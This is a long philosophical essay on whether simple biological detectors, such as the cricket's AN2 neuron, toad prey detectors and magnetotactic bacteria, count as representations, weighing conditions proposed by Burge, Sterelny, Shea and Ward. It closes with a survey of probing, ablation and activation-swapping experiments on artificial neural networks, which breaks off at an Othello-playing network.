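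Neander's answer fits Ewert's research on toads, which examined which visible features their brains detect. Explaining why toads benefit from detecting those features fits Millikan's answer better. But a successful snap also depended on conditions other than food, such as nothing blocking the tongue, and Millikan needs a principled reason to exclude those conditions from what the detector represents.

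Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle whether a frog's detector represents food or small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things they met were flies, so frogs caught flies by snapping at them. Selection favoured frogs that caught more flies, however we describe what they were aiming at. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* credits this objection with a leading role in persuading people that the whole project of explaining content naturalistically might fail.

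Elliott Sober's work on selection suggests a reply. He describes a toy in which balls fall through a series of sieves. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since a small enough ball of any colour would get through. So two properties can always occur together even though only one of them affects what is selected.

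If we apply this to the frog, both properties turn out to matter, but at different steps:

small dark moving thing → signal → snap → food → survival

Frogs would not have seen flies that were much paler, and would have gained nothing by catching flies that contained no nourishment. So Fodor is wrong if he means that evolutionary history cannot distinguish a fly's darkness from its nourishment. But the history doesn't settle whether the signal's content is the property that sets it off or the property that made responding to it worthwhile. Millikan and Neander agree about how frogs evolved but disagree about which part of that process a theory of content should use.

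Many other detectors raise the same problem. Male sticklebacks attack fish with red bellies, which in the mating season are usually rival males. Artiga notes that philosophers dispute whether the internal state that triggers the attack means "red belly" or "male stickleback". In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan wrote that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as precise as those we take mental representations to have.

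Detectors can still be wrong under any of the three contents in the table, since each makes the signal false when an electrode produces it. Artiga makes the same point about the cricket. Even if AN2's firing means "ultrasound" rather than "bat", it was false when Nolen and Hoy made the neuron fire in silence. The choice of content affects only how often the cricket is wrong.

Millikan adds that a signal like the frog's has two kinds of content, a description of the situation ("food there") and a command ("snap there"). This makes sense of a mistake Ewert observed in toads. When a black stripe moves lengthwise against a white background, a toad snaps at its front end and usually catches it. When a white stripe moves against a black background, the toad snaps at the back end and usually misses. If the white stripe were a real worm, the toad would be right that there was food but would still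 aim at the wrong place.

### Which way is the oxygen?

Fred Dretske raised a similar problem in 1986 with bacteria that follow the Earth's magnetic field to water with little oxygen. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downwards towards magnetic north. Magnetosomes, the tiny magnets inside the bacteria, point them north, so they swim down, away from the surface, where the oxygen would kill them.

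Suppose a bar magnet held above the bacteria makes them swim upward and die. If the alignment of their magnetosomes means "less oxygen this way" or "magnetic north this way", it is false. If it means only "the field here points this way", it is true, because the magnetosomes are aligned with the local field, which the bar magnet has changed.

We could also carry the bacteria to the southern hemisphere, where the field slopes upwards towards the north. They would again swim north and die at the surface. This time "magnetic north this way" would be true and only "less oxygen this way" would be false.

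The content "the field here" is proximal because it concerns what acts directly on the bacterium, while "less oxygen" is distal. In general, the more proximal the content, the fewer mistakes we can attribute to the organism. A bacterium that represents "the field here" is wrong only if something interferes with its magnetosomes.

Dretske concluded that we don't have to attribute distal content to these bacteria's magnetosomes. We can say that their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, and that doing so normally leads the bacteria to safety. He thought clear cases of misrepresentation require an organism that can detect the same distal condition in more than one way.

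Millikan would say the content is "less oxygen", because the bacteria need oxygen-poor water. This makes the content distal, but the argument relies on her view that the consumer's needs determine content, which Neander disputes.

Ewert's toads are a slightly stronger case for representation than the bacteria. A 5 mm square at 70 mm and a 10 mm square at 140 mm take up the same angle in a toad's view. When Ewert's group varied the size and distance of a square, cells in the retina responded to its angle, but neurons in the tectum of freely moving toads responded to its actual size. In toads immobilised with drugs, both groups of cells responded to the angle. So the neurons that help to start a hunt seem to respond to a property of the object itself, at least when the toad can move, though this falls well short of showing that they represent food.

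### Three demands about error

Some philosophers think that a representation needs more than the possibility of being false. Artiga separates three demands that they often run together:

1. The state can be false.
2. The system can use the state when the thing it represents is absent.
3. The system can detect its own errors.

Mark Rowlands, for example, says that an organism must be able to use a representation to guide its behaviour when the feature it represents is absent. If this means only that the state can occur and cause behaviour without that feature, AN2 meets the requirement whenever a loudspeaker makes a cricket turn. But the requirement could also mean off-line use, such as planning a route across town while sitting at home. Artiga points out that Paweł Gładziejewski moves from the weaker version to the stronger one in consecutive sentences, as though they were the same.

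Some of Lettvin's contrast detectors in the frog's eye are a borderline case of off-line use. If an edge had been in view before the light went out, they kept firing faintly in the dark for at least a minute. They didn't do this if the experimenters introduced an edge after dark, so the firing depended on something the frog could no longer see. To count as off-line use, the firing would also have to guide what the frog did in the dark, which the experiment didn't test.

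Artiga thinks only the first demand follows from the reasons philosophers care about misrepresentation. They noticed that we can represent things that never happened. Someone can believe that Napoleon died at Waterloo, although there is no such event for the belief to be related to. This requires a state that can be false, but nobody has to use the state for planning or find out that it is false. Artiga adds that a system would seem to need representations of its own representations to detect its errors, and he sees no reason why it should need these more complex representations in order to have simpler ones.

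Mark Bickhard and Marcin Miłkowski defend the third demand. Fodor had already hinted at it when he wrote that he and Macbeth could both recover from their mistakes, whereas a frog has no way of telling flies from pellets (reported by Bielecka and Miłkowski in *Representationalism and Rationality*). Bickhard made error detection a condition on any naturalistic theory of content. In his version, an agent only has to register that an action has not turned out as anticipated. This partly answers Artiga's worry, because a frog could register that its mouth is empty without representing its own visual states.

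Bielecka and Miłkowski explain what error detection adds by comparing two ways to control a steam engine. In the Watt governor, weights spin faster and rise as the engine speeds up, which closes the steam valve. Suppose the governor should keep the engine at 100 revolutions per minute, but the weights stick at the position for 100 while the engine runs at 120. The valve stays as it is, and nothing in the governor responds to the mistake. Bielecka and Miłkowski say this governor measures and controls the engine's speed but doesn't represent it.

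Suppose a controller has three independent gauges, which read 100, 120 and 120. It can give less weight to the first gauge and close the valve. The outcome therefore depends on each gauge's accuracy as well as its reading. This is the best case for the third demand, because accuracy has an effect inside the system. By contrast, the causal chain from AN2 to the steering muscles seems to run the same way whether the firing is true or false, which is why critics say that its content plays no causal role.

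But this shows that error detection makes accuracy matter to a system, not that a state can be false only if the system can detect the error. Fitting two more gauges to the engine doesn't change how the first one relates to the engine's speed. If its reading of 100 is wrong after we fit them, it is hard to see why it wasn't wrong before.

Requiring that a system be able to check a state before that state can represent anything also threatens a regress. To discover that one state is false, a system has to compare it with another. If the second state must also be checkable, it needs a third, and so on. The states could check one another, but then none of them represents anything until all of them do. A defender of the requirement could accept this and say that content belongs first to the whole arrangement. Otherwise, some states must represent without being checkable, as Artiga claims.

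Toads may also be better at recovering from mistakes than Fodor's remark about frogs suggests. Ewert reports that if a toad sees the same worm-like dummy repeatedly, it eventually stops responding. A dummy of the same size with different markings can then bring back the full response. The toad might be learning that the first dummy isn't food, or it might be responding less to anything familiar. One could test this by comparing its responses to dummies it fails to eat and to equally familiar prey it succeeds in eating.

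Hand-fed toads become less selective about what they treat as prey. Experience can therefore change the response, but here the toad learns to accept more things as food rather than to reject things it has mistaken for food. In the cricket, nobody has traced a mechanism that checks, after the insect turns, whether there was a bat.

### False, or only unsuccessful?

Artiga argues that pheromone traps show we need false content, because they attract male moths when no female is there. But past selection alone can explain the flight. Males that followed the pheromone tended to find females, and the male that flies to a trap has inherited their response. Past selection also explains why the flight fails, since the response is for reaching females and the trap doesn't contain one. So we can explain both the moth's behaviour and its failure without saying that anything in the moth was false. Artiga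 would reply, as he does to Burge, that describing this history already describes the content. But then the trap gives no independent support to the view that the moth misrepresents anything.

Not every failure of this sort involves falsehood. Haemoglobin has the function of carrying oxygen from the lungs, but carbon monoxide binds to it more tightly than oxygen does, so a person who breathes in enough carbon monoxide can suffocate even though their haemoglobin is healthy. As with the moth, a working mechanism meets the wrong thing and the result is fatal, but nobody would say that the haemoglobin falsely represented carbon monoxide as oxygen.

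A teleosemanticist can point out that the moth's antennae send a signal to the systems that control his flight, and that those systems respond to the signal in place of the female, whereas nothing in the blood uses the haemoglobin's state as a guide to whether oxygen is present. This is a good reason to distinguish the moth's failure from the haemoglobin's, but a weaker reason to put the moth's failure in the same category as a person's false belief.

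Bielecka and Miłkowski's main example of a false belief is Alice, a student who waits at a stop for the 9:05 bus, unaware that the company cancelled the service the day before. Her waiting would look irrational without the false belief. The belief also leads us to expect that she will probably tell a stranger who asks that the bus is due, and that she will probably leave if she reads about the cancellation. We couldn't have predicted any of this from the evolution of human brains. By contrast, if we say that the moth falsely represents a female, we should expect him to fly to the trap and perhaps start courting, but the history of selection already leads us to expect both.

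## Must a representation be less tied to its stimulus than a detector is?

Alice's false belief about the bus could have come from a printed timetable, a friend or the sight of other people waiting, and it could have led her to wait, run or reassure a stranger. The moth's internal state has one trigger, the pheromone, and one effect. Many philosophers think this difference is why the belief represents something and the moth's state does not. They say a representation must be decoupled from particular stimuli, particular responses, or both.

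By definition, no detector is decoupled in either way. The dispute is over whether decoupling matters to representation. According to Artiga, a condition of this sort must identify a property that uncontroversial representations have, that detectors lack, and that is relevant to whether a state represents. Body weight fails the last requirement, since every human belief belongs to an animal heavier than a cricket, but this doesn't show that representation requires a heavy body.

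### Fodor's paramecium

In 1986, Jerry Fodor tried to explain why paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, don't have mental representations. He was defending the theory that thinking uses internal representations. Critics had objected that, without a principled limit, we could attribute them to simpler and simpler things. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, reports that Fodor thought that if the objection held, we would have no good reason to deny representations to paper clips.

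Fodor calls a property nomic if it figures in laws of nature, and he thought that a creature needs internal representations to respond selectively to a property that is not nomic. The brightness of a light and the concentration of a chemical are nomic, so a law could connect them directly to what a paramecium does. Being a crumpled shirt is not nomic. Crumpled shirts come in any colour and fold in countless ways, and there are no laws of physics or biology about them, yet a person can pick one out at a glance. By this test the cricket's AN2 neuron does not represent, because the cricket responds to the pitch and loudness of a sound, which are nomic properties.

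A vending machine is a problem for Fodor's test. It accepts five-pound notes and rejects other paper of the same size. Being a five-pound note, like being a crumpled shirt, is not a property in physics. If the machine responds to that property, it has representations, and the test fails to exclude simple devices. Fodor could reply that the machine responds only to a combination of nomic properties, such as the note's length and how its ink reflects infrared light. But someone could also say that a person looking at a crumpled shirt responds only to nomic properties of the light coming from it. To choose between these descriptions, we would already need to know which systems represent. Silvers offers other counterexamples and finds Fodor's arguments for the distinction inconclusive.

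### One cue or many

The philosopher Kim Sterelny's condition is easier to apply. He proposed that an animal represents something only if it can track that thing through several different cues. He contrasts ants that remove their dead with piping plovers, shorebirds that lure predators away from their young.

In 2009, Choe and colleagues showed that living ants mask the chemicals that trigger corpse removal. Researchers had once thought that ants recognised corpses by the fatty acids that form as a body decays. Choe and colleagues tested Argentine ants by putting extracts of dead ants on live pupae, and according to Artiga, workers carried 90% of these pupae to the refuse pile. *Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects* notes that the masking chemicals, dolichodial and iridomyrmecin, diminish rapidly after death, which lets the colony recognise a corpse early.

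A piping plover protects its nestlings with a display that distracts predators. Carolyn Ristau showed in 1991 that the display depends on the intruder's distance from the nest, its direction of approach and the threat it poses. A hawk's shadow and a person walking up the beach look very different, but either could set off the display.

Suppose a bird can notice a predator by its outline, sound or movement, and that each cue is available in 60% of approaches, independently of the others. The bird misses a predator only when all three cues are unavailable, so it notices 1 − 0.4³, or about 94% of them. If wind drowns out every sound, the bird still notices 1 − 0.4², or 84%. A bird that relied on sound alone would notice 60% on a calm day and none in the wind.

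Sterelny connects this to Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's distinction between two kinds of explanation. An actual-sequence explanation of Barcelona's win in the 2015 Champions League final would list every pass, foul and goal. A robust-process explanation identifies what would have produced the same result in slightly different circumstances. For example, Barcelona controlled the midfield, so they would probably have won even if one of their shots had missed.

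The robust-process explanation of the plover's display includes an approaching predator. If the hawk had come from the other side, its shadow would have fallen elsewhere, but the bird would still have displayed. Sterelny thinks the robust-process explanation of the ant's behavior includes only the chemicals. Ants carry a live pupa to the refuse pile if it has the right chemicals on it, and they leave a corpse without them where it is. He therefore attributes representations to plovers but not to ants.

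Artiga first replies that the ant and the plover might differ in what they represent, not in whether they represent anything. Perhaps the ant represents a chemical and the plover represents danger. Someone who agrees with Neander about the frog, and so bases content on what the visual system can respond to, could easily accept this. Artiga admits that the question is hard to settle, but the burden of proof seems to fall on Sterelny. The robust-process explanation of the ant's behaviour refers to chemicals outside the ant, so Sterelny needs a further reason why a state cannot represent them.

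Artiga also argues that the ant's behaviour has a robust-process explanation that mentions dead ants. If Argentine ants had evolved to detect fatty acids, or a lack of movement, they would still have carried out their dead. *Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects* describes real cases with different cues: termites give off more of certain chemicals immediately after death, and a brood pheromone leads honeybee workers to remove brood. Each case still involves a dead nestmate or brood.

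An obvious objection is that Artiga has to imagine a different evolutionary history, while Sterelny only has to imagine the hawk flying in from another direction. Artiga accepts this difference but thinks it can't affect whether something represents, because if it did, people couldn't have innate representations. He cites research by David Rakison and Jaime Derringer suggesting that five-month-old infants have an innate template for spiders. A small body with curved legs triggers the template, and another cue would do so only if humans had evolved differently.

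This example is weaker evidence than Artiga takes it to be. A sceptic about detectors could deny that the infants' response is uncontroversially a representation. The template presumably also works when the spider's distance and position change, which makes it more flexible than a response to one chemical. And robust-process explanations become very easy to find if we may imagine different histories. If a thermostat's manufacturer had used a tube of mercury instead of a metal strip, the furnace would still have come on when the room got cold. Artiga shows that a distal explanation of the ant's behaviour exists, but the plover itself has alternative ways of noticing a predator, and the Argentine ant, as far as the experiment shows, lacks such alternatives.

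Some insects that remove corpses are less limited. *The Impact of Termiticides on Termite Corpse Management* reports that a dead worker of one termite species gives off two chemicals that peak and then diminish over about 16 hours, while decay later produces others, including phenol and indole. If termites respond to the early and late chemicals separately, they have more than one way to track death. *Differential Behavioral Responses of Solenopsis invicta* reports that fire ants remove the corpses of strangers faster than those of nestmates, so their response also seems to depend on more than one chemical signature. Some insects that dispose of their dead would therefore meet Sterelny's condition and others would not, depending on how many smells each species can use.

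### Seeing the same thing in a different light

Burge's version of the condition concerns perceptual constancy, or representing a property as the same even when stimulation of the sense organs varies. Lightness is an example. Suppose a sheet of white paper reflects 80% of the light falling on it and a lump of coal reflects 5%. The paper lies in the shade, where it receives 100 units of light, and the coal in the sun, where it receives 2,000. The paper then sends 80 units towards the eye and the coal sends 100. A cell that responds only to how much light arrives will respond more strongly to the coal.

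People nevertheless see the paper as white and the coal as black. To do this, the visual system has to estimate how much light is falling on each surface. Dividing the light that reaches the eye by the light that falls on the surface gives 80/100, or 0.8, for the paper and 100/2,000, or 0.05, for the coal. These ratios are properties of the surfaces and stay the same if a cloud covers the sun.

This is why Burge denies that the retina's pattern of light intensities is a representation. The pattern varies with the light reaching the eye, whatever combination of surface and illumination produced it. Burge calls this registering information. He thinks perception begins when constancies allow the animal to separate what is out in the world from what is happening at its receptors.

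The vision scientist Palmer calls the retina's activity a representation, and someone who agrees can reply that it represents the light at the eye. It can even do so falsely, since pressing gently on the side of a closed eye makes cells in the retina fire, and you see a patch of light that isn't there. Burge would answer that calling the firing false adds nothing, but that repeats the exclusion argument. Artiga similarly complains that philosophers rarely argue for a decoupling requirement, and that when they do, they usually rely on the claim that we can explain coupled states without mentioning representation.

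Burge doesn't offer constancy as an independent test of representation. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, quotes him admitting that he defines constancy in terms of perception and representation, so using it to decide which states represent would be circular. Burge thinks only that constancy and perceptual representation roughly go together, and he accepts that there are borderline cases.

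Ward also points out that every condition of this kind depends on how different two stimuli must be to count as different. An object seen from one millimetre further away casts a slightly different image on the retina. If that makes it a new stimulus, even early sensory cells respond in the same way to many stimuli, and they would count as representing. Burge requires "significant" variation, but anyone who uses constancy to draw a sharp line needs to specify how much variation is significant.

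Constancy is more clearly useful for explaining why a state represents something distal. With the magnetic bacteria, it was hard to say whether the content was "the field here" or "less oxygen". Schulte keeps the teleosemantic idea that representations depend on functions but requires a constancy mechanism for perceptual representation. If a system has the function of producing the same state for a large object whether it is near or far, that state seems to concern the object's size, since the size of the retinal image changes with distance. The bacteria have no such mechanism for oxygen.

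Whether a neuron meets Schulte's condition does not depend simply on how complex the animal is. Toads and frogs are philosophers' favourite examples of animals whose behaviour is controlled by detectors, yet the toad neurons that Ewert found responding to an object's actual size seem to meet the condition. AN2 probably doesn't, because nothing known about the neuron would enable it to respond differently to a faint bat close by and a loud one further away if both produced the same sound at the ear.

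### Robust outcomes and active consumers

In Shea's theory, the flexibility lies in how a system produces its outcome. Representations belong to systems with robust outcome functions, that is, systems that produce the same outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. For example, a person reaching for a cup can get hold of it from different starting positions and can correct her movement if someone nudges her arm.

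One of Artiga's three replies is that content can also explain success in less flexible systems. This is plausible if content explains success in the first place, but the case of the cricket left that open.

Artiga also points out that most detectors count as robust on a weak reading of the word. Neurons in the early auditory system of guinea pigs adjust their sensitivity when a sound continues, probably to suit the surroundings, and researchers have suggested that the cricket neuron AN2 does something similar. One could add that a cricket turns left to avoid a bat on its right and right to avoid one on its left, so it reaches the same outcome from two different inputs. Artiga doubts that Shea would accept this weak reading. But if Shea rejects it, he has to say how wide the range of inputs must be, and Ward raised the same difficulty about constancy.

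Artiga's remaining point is that Shea gives sufficient conditions for representation, not necessary ones, so detectors could represent in some other way. This is correct, but it shows only that Shea's theory is compatible with the liberal view, which is no reason to count detectors as representations.

Patrick Butlin thinks that even a simple sensor can produce a representation if an active consumer uses its output. The contrast between passive and active consumers is roughly that between a loudspeaker cone, whose movement the current determines, and a driver who sees that the fuel is low and changes a journey she is already making. Ward notes that Butlin considers requiring an active consumer to be able to respond to one signal in many ways, but rejects this requirement.

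The cricket is a difficult case for this condition. Its brain lets AN2 trigger steering only during flight, so the consumer does not respond to every burst. But two switches in series also pass a current only when both are closed, and nobody would call the second switch active. Until someone identifies the neurons that control the steering, we can't tell whether they do much more than such a switch does.

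### States that direct action

All of these conditions were designed mainly for states that respond to the world. Ward asks what makes a state that directs behaviour, such as a motor command, a representation. She starts by contrasting two states in the motor system. When a motoneuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle contract in the only way it can. A state in the premotor cortex can make a monkey grasp something with different fingers and movements, depending on the object's shape and slipperiness and where the hand starts. Ward counts the premotor state as a representation and the motoneuron's firing as a mere trigger.

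On her account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it meets two requirements:

1. It makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome, so that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome.
2. It can bring about that outcome through different behaviours.

The first requirement excludes states of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced. They help her throw a ball, but they also help with almost everything else she does, so they don't represent throwing. The second requirement depends on what the state could do, so a premotor state that has always produced the same grasp still meets it if losing a finger would lead the state to produce a different one.

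Ward's reason is that representations explain how a system keeps something constant while other things vary. For example, an animal can recognise an object from many views and reach a goal by many routes. If a state always prompts the same movement, she thinks a simple causal explanation is enough. Artiga would reply to this as he did to Burge. But Ward also has a positive reason for attributing content to the premotor state. We can say what the monkey's different movements have in common by naming their goal, but not by listing muscle contractions.

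The problem of how to count behaviours arises again here and is more serious. A motoneuron meets its muscle at many junctions, so one could say it has many ways of making the muscle contract. A heart can pump blood at 80 beats per minute or at 90. If these count as different behaviours, both the motoneuron and the heart pass the test. Ward suggests that researchers' explanatory interests could determine which differences count, but she recognises that the same state might then represent in one context and not in another. Alternatively, two behaviours could count as different only if a consumer treats them differently. She leaves open whether this can be worked out without circularity.

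Ward takes no position on whether receptors represent the world, but her condition bears on Millikan's claim that simple signals both describe a situation and give a command. AN2 seems to meet the first requirement, because bursts with more spikes produce larger turns. But as far as anyone knows, AN2 helps the cricket escape only by making it steer, so "turn away" would be a trigger and not a command. Theorists who model signaling as a game between a sender and a receiver conclude the opposite, that a signal is most like a command when the receiver always responds to it in the same way. Ward answers that these theorists assume the signal is already a representation. A fixed response isn't enough to make it one, because blood also responds in a fixed way to a heartbeat, and a heartbeat isn't a command.

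### Where the conditions disagree

These conditions draw different lines between detectors and representations. The table applies them to five cases. Retinal ganglion cells carry signals from the eye to the brain, and place cells in a rat's brain fire when the rat is in a particular location. "Probably" and "doubtful" mark cases where the evidence is thin or the condition is vague. The last row uses only the flexibility of response that Sterelny and Ward both emphasise, because Ward's full condition applies only to states that direct action.

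| Condition | Retinal ganglion cell | AN2 | Argentine ant's corpse signal | Plover's predator signal | Rat's place cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective response to a nonnomic property (Fodor) | No | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| Several alternative cues (Sterelny) | No | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Perceptual constancy (Burge, Schulte) | No | No | No | Probably | Doubtful |
| Part of a system with robust outcomes (Shea) | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
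| Active consumer (Butlin) | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| Can lead to different behaviours (Sterelny, Ward) | Yes | No | No | Probably | Yes |

A retinal ganglion cell responds to a narrow kind of stimulus, but the brain uses its signals for reading, catching balls and recognising friends. It therefore fails the conditions on what produces a signal but tends to meet those on what the signal contributes to. AN2 also has a narrow trigger, but its signals lead to a fixed response. Philosophers who call both cells detectors are grouping states that the proposed conditions often separate. If flexible use is what matters, a person could reasonably hold that the ganglion cell represents and AN2 doesn't.

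The place cell is rated "doubtful" for a different reason. It can keep firing in the same location while the rat's view changes, which resembles constancy, but it isn't clearly a perceptual state. Place cells are also convincing representations partly because they work together as a map, which none of these conditions covers.

### Saliva, hormones and thermostats

If we drop all these conditions, we face the opposite worry, that far too many things will count as representing. Critics use this worry in a reductio of teleosemantics. They argue that the theory implies that detectors represent, but that the same reasoning implies that many other things represent when they plainly don't, so the theory is false.

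Artiga quickly dismisses tree rings and smoke, which have no consumer that evolved to use them. Other cases are harder:

- Saliva comes from glands and prepares the digestive system for food. Sterelny objects that, according to teleosemantics, it represents food.
- When the blood becomes too concentrated, the brain's hypothalamus releases the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. Schulte thinks that any naturalistic theory that counts detectors will probably count vasopressin as a representation too.
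- The immune system reacts reliably to infections. Ramsey thinks nobody would say that its job is to represent them.
- A thermostat's metal strip, which Dretske already counts as a representation, has a designer instead of an evolutionary history.

Artiga first responds that we could add conditions that exclude some of these without excluding detectors. One such condition is arbitrariness, which several biologists and philosophers have appealed to in debating whether genes carry information in a more than statistical sense. A signal is arbitrary if some other state could have done the same job. Many other neurons or firing patterns could have linked a bat's ultrasound to steering, but saliva couldn't help with digestion if its chemistry were very different.

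He also sketches a more promising idea. Food does you good directly, but a signal that there is food helps you only because the food is there. On this view, a representation helps its consumer by matching something else that explains the consumer's success. By this standard, saliva and haemoglobin are not representations, because saliva acts on food directly and haemoglobin carries the oxygen itself. Vasopressin still counts as one, because it helps by making the kidneys act when the blood is too concentrated. In the immune system, an antibody that sticks to a virus and disables it is not a representation, because it acts on the virus directly, but a molecule that an infected cell releases to warn neighbouring cells is a signal.

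Ganson makes a similar distinction about plants. Some plant proteins that respond to light use its energy to make sugar, and others use it to repair damaged DNA. Plants use photoreceptors, by contrast, to get information from light about something else, such as which way to grow or the time of day. So a liberal who counts a plant's photoreceptors as representations doesn't have to count its whole machinery for photosynthesis.

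These distinctions show that the liberal view doesn't make everything a representation, since they separate signals from materials and tools. But most critics already accept that a hormone is a signal. They doubt that a signal of this kind can be true or false.

Second, Artiga accepts the remaining cases. Biologists routinely call hormones chemical messengers and compare them to nerve signals, so it doesn't trouble him that vasopressin represents something. Finally, he argues that a few odd results have to be weighed against a theory's successes elsewhere. It may be impossible to find a general theory of representation that fits the central cases and has no strange consequences in marginal ones.

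This is a fair reply to a reductio, but it helps the strong liberal view less, because that view counts detectors as full instances of representation. If AN2 and vasopressin qualify for the same reason, then either vasopressin is also a full instance or there is some further difference between them. That difference is not obviously that AN2 is in a nervous system, since Artiga includes the Venus flytrap, which has none.

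Some people may resist saying that hormones and plants represent because they assume that representing is what makes something a mind. Ramsey (2017), in *Must cognition be representational?*, argues against defining cognition this way, partly because it encourages notions of representation so weak that they explain nothing. If cognition doesn't require representing, we can take the cricket's nervous system seriously without saying that AN2 represents a bat. Liberals can also separate the two, since a hormone could represent without a kidney having a mind if representing doesn't require cognition.

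### Would degrees settle it?

One might say that representation comes in degrees, since cues, constancies and responses all vary in number. AN2 would then be near the bottom, the plover higher up and human belief near the top, and there would be no need to decide how many cues are enough.

Such a scale could measure how many fewer links we need to list when we suppose that an animal has an internal state between cues and responses. Suppose an animal can notice a predator through five cues and has four possible responses, and that any cue can lead to any response. Listing every link from cue to response takes 20 entries (5 × 4). If we suppose that all the cues produce one internal state, which leads to all the responses, we need only nine (5 + 4).

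| Cues | Responses | Direct links | Links through one internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

When a state links only one cue to one response, mentioning the state makes the description longer. There may still be good reasons to mention it, since AN2 is real and an experimenter can record from it. But it doesn't simplify our account of the cricket's behaviour as a state with many causes and effects would. This explains why decoupling seems so important to Sterelny and Ward, and why there is no obvious number of cues at which representation should begin.

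However, the scale measures how much an intermediate state simplifies an explanation, and a state can do that without having content. In a building's fire alarm system, five smoke sensors might each need to trigger four sirens. Wiring every sensor to every siren would take 20 wires, and connecting them all through one control panel would take nine, whether or not the panel's activity represents a fire. If we call this saving a degree of representation, Burge and Artiga can agree that the cricket's AN2 neuron has very little of it, and they would no longer need to argue about how many cues are enough. But Burge can still deny that the neuron's firing is ever false, and Artiga can still insist that it is false whenever there is no bat.

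## What do experiments show about detectors in artificial networks?

Much of the argument about AN2 depends on facts that nobody has yet been able to collect, such as which neurons in the cricket's brain turn AN2's signal into steering. In an artificial neural network, researchers can record every part at once, run the network again on exactly the same input, and change one internal state while leaving the others as they were.

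An artificial network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of earlier units, using weights adjusted during training. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. A direction in this space is a particular mixture of units. For example, if two units have activations of 3 and 1, the activation along the direction (0.8, 0.6) is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. A feature is a unit or direction that responds to some property of the input, so it has at least the input side of a detector.

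Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. Two of them help to sort the experiments:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.

Harding also requires that the activations be able to misrepresent the property. Baker and colleagues distinguish three usages of "representation". The information criterion roughly matches the broadest of these, and the use criterion roughly matches the strictest.

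### Finding what excites a unit

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a study of units that respond to curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They started with a random image and adjusted its pixels to raise one unit's activation, which produced an image full of curves. The photographs that activated the unit most also contained curves, all facing roughly the same way. When the researchers drew curves and rotated them away from the angle that activated one unit most, that unit's activation fell and another curve unit's rose.

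This resembles Lettvin's work on the frog's eye, except that the OpenAI researchers could also read the network's weights. They traced how the curve units combine the activations of earlier units that respond to short lines, and they built working curve detectors by setting the weights by hand. This is unusually good evidence about what a unit responds to and why, but weaker evidence about what the unit contributes to classifying a photograph.

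### Reading a property off the activations

Often no single unit responds to the property that interests researchers, so they train a probe. Suppose they want to know whether a language model's activations carry information about the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. They run the model on thousands of sentences, record the activations at one layer, and label each sentence "singular" or "plural". They then adjust the probe's weights, but not the language model's, until the probe predicts the labels from the activations, and test it on new sentences.

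Harding counts a successful probe as showing that the activations carry information. The probe's score gives a minimum for how much, since a better probe might find more. If the two labels are equally common, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about each sentence's label. If the probe's average loss on new sentences is 0.2 bits, the activations remove at least 0.8 bits of that uncertainty.

A probe's high score can be misleading, because a sufficiently powerful probe could work out a sentence's grammar by itself, even if the network had merely preserved the sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar, and a network that preserves the sentence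 loses none of that information.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect when a probe is memorising its labels. They give every word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The random labels have nothing to do with language, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, most of its success on parts of speech could come from memorising. If it still scores 97% on parts of speech but only 60% on random labels, the activations probably make parts of speech easy to read.

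Even then, the network might not use the information, just as the cricket doesn't seem to use the firing rate within an AN2 burst. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Researchers can suppress or activate parts of a network much as Nolen and Hoy did with AN2. Ablation removes a feature, for example by setting its activation to zero, and steering adds activation along a direction. Researchers can also copy the activations that one input produces into the network while it processes another.

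One ablation method is to train a linear probe for a property, remove the direction the probe relies on, and repeat until no linear probe can find the property. If the network then does worse at its task, it may have been using information about the property. But removing any direction can do damage, so Yanai Elazar and colleagues also removed random directions for comparison. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much the network's performance fell when they removed that property.

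Harding adds that the network must get worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about number changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information to choose the verb. If the model instead produces "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its output has changed but it still treats the subject as singular. The intervention should also leave other information unchanged. An ablation that scrambled the sentence's structure might also make "is" and "are" equally likely, because the model could no longer tell whether the verb goes with "man" or "children".

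Swapping gives a more precise test because it lets researchers predict a particular new answer. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think one layer stores the sum of the first two. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network answers 6. Given 4, 5 and 1, it answers 10. We copy the supposed sum from the 4, 5, 1 run into the 1, 2, 3 run. If we are right, the network should now add 9 and 3 and answer 12, which isn't the correct answer to either problem. That result would be hard to explain as mere damage to the network.

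### A network trained on Othello

The most thoroughly studied example combines probes with interventions and uses Othello, a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Each disc a player places must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns each square, because later moves may have flipped a disc several times.

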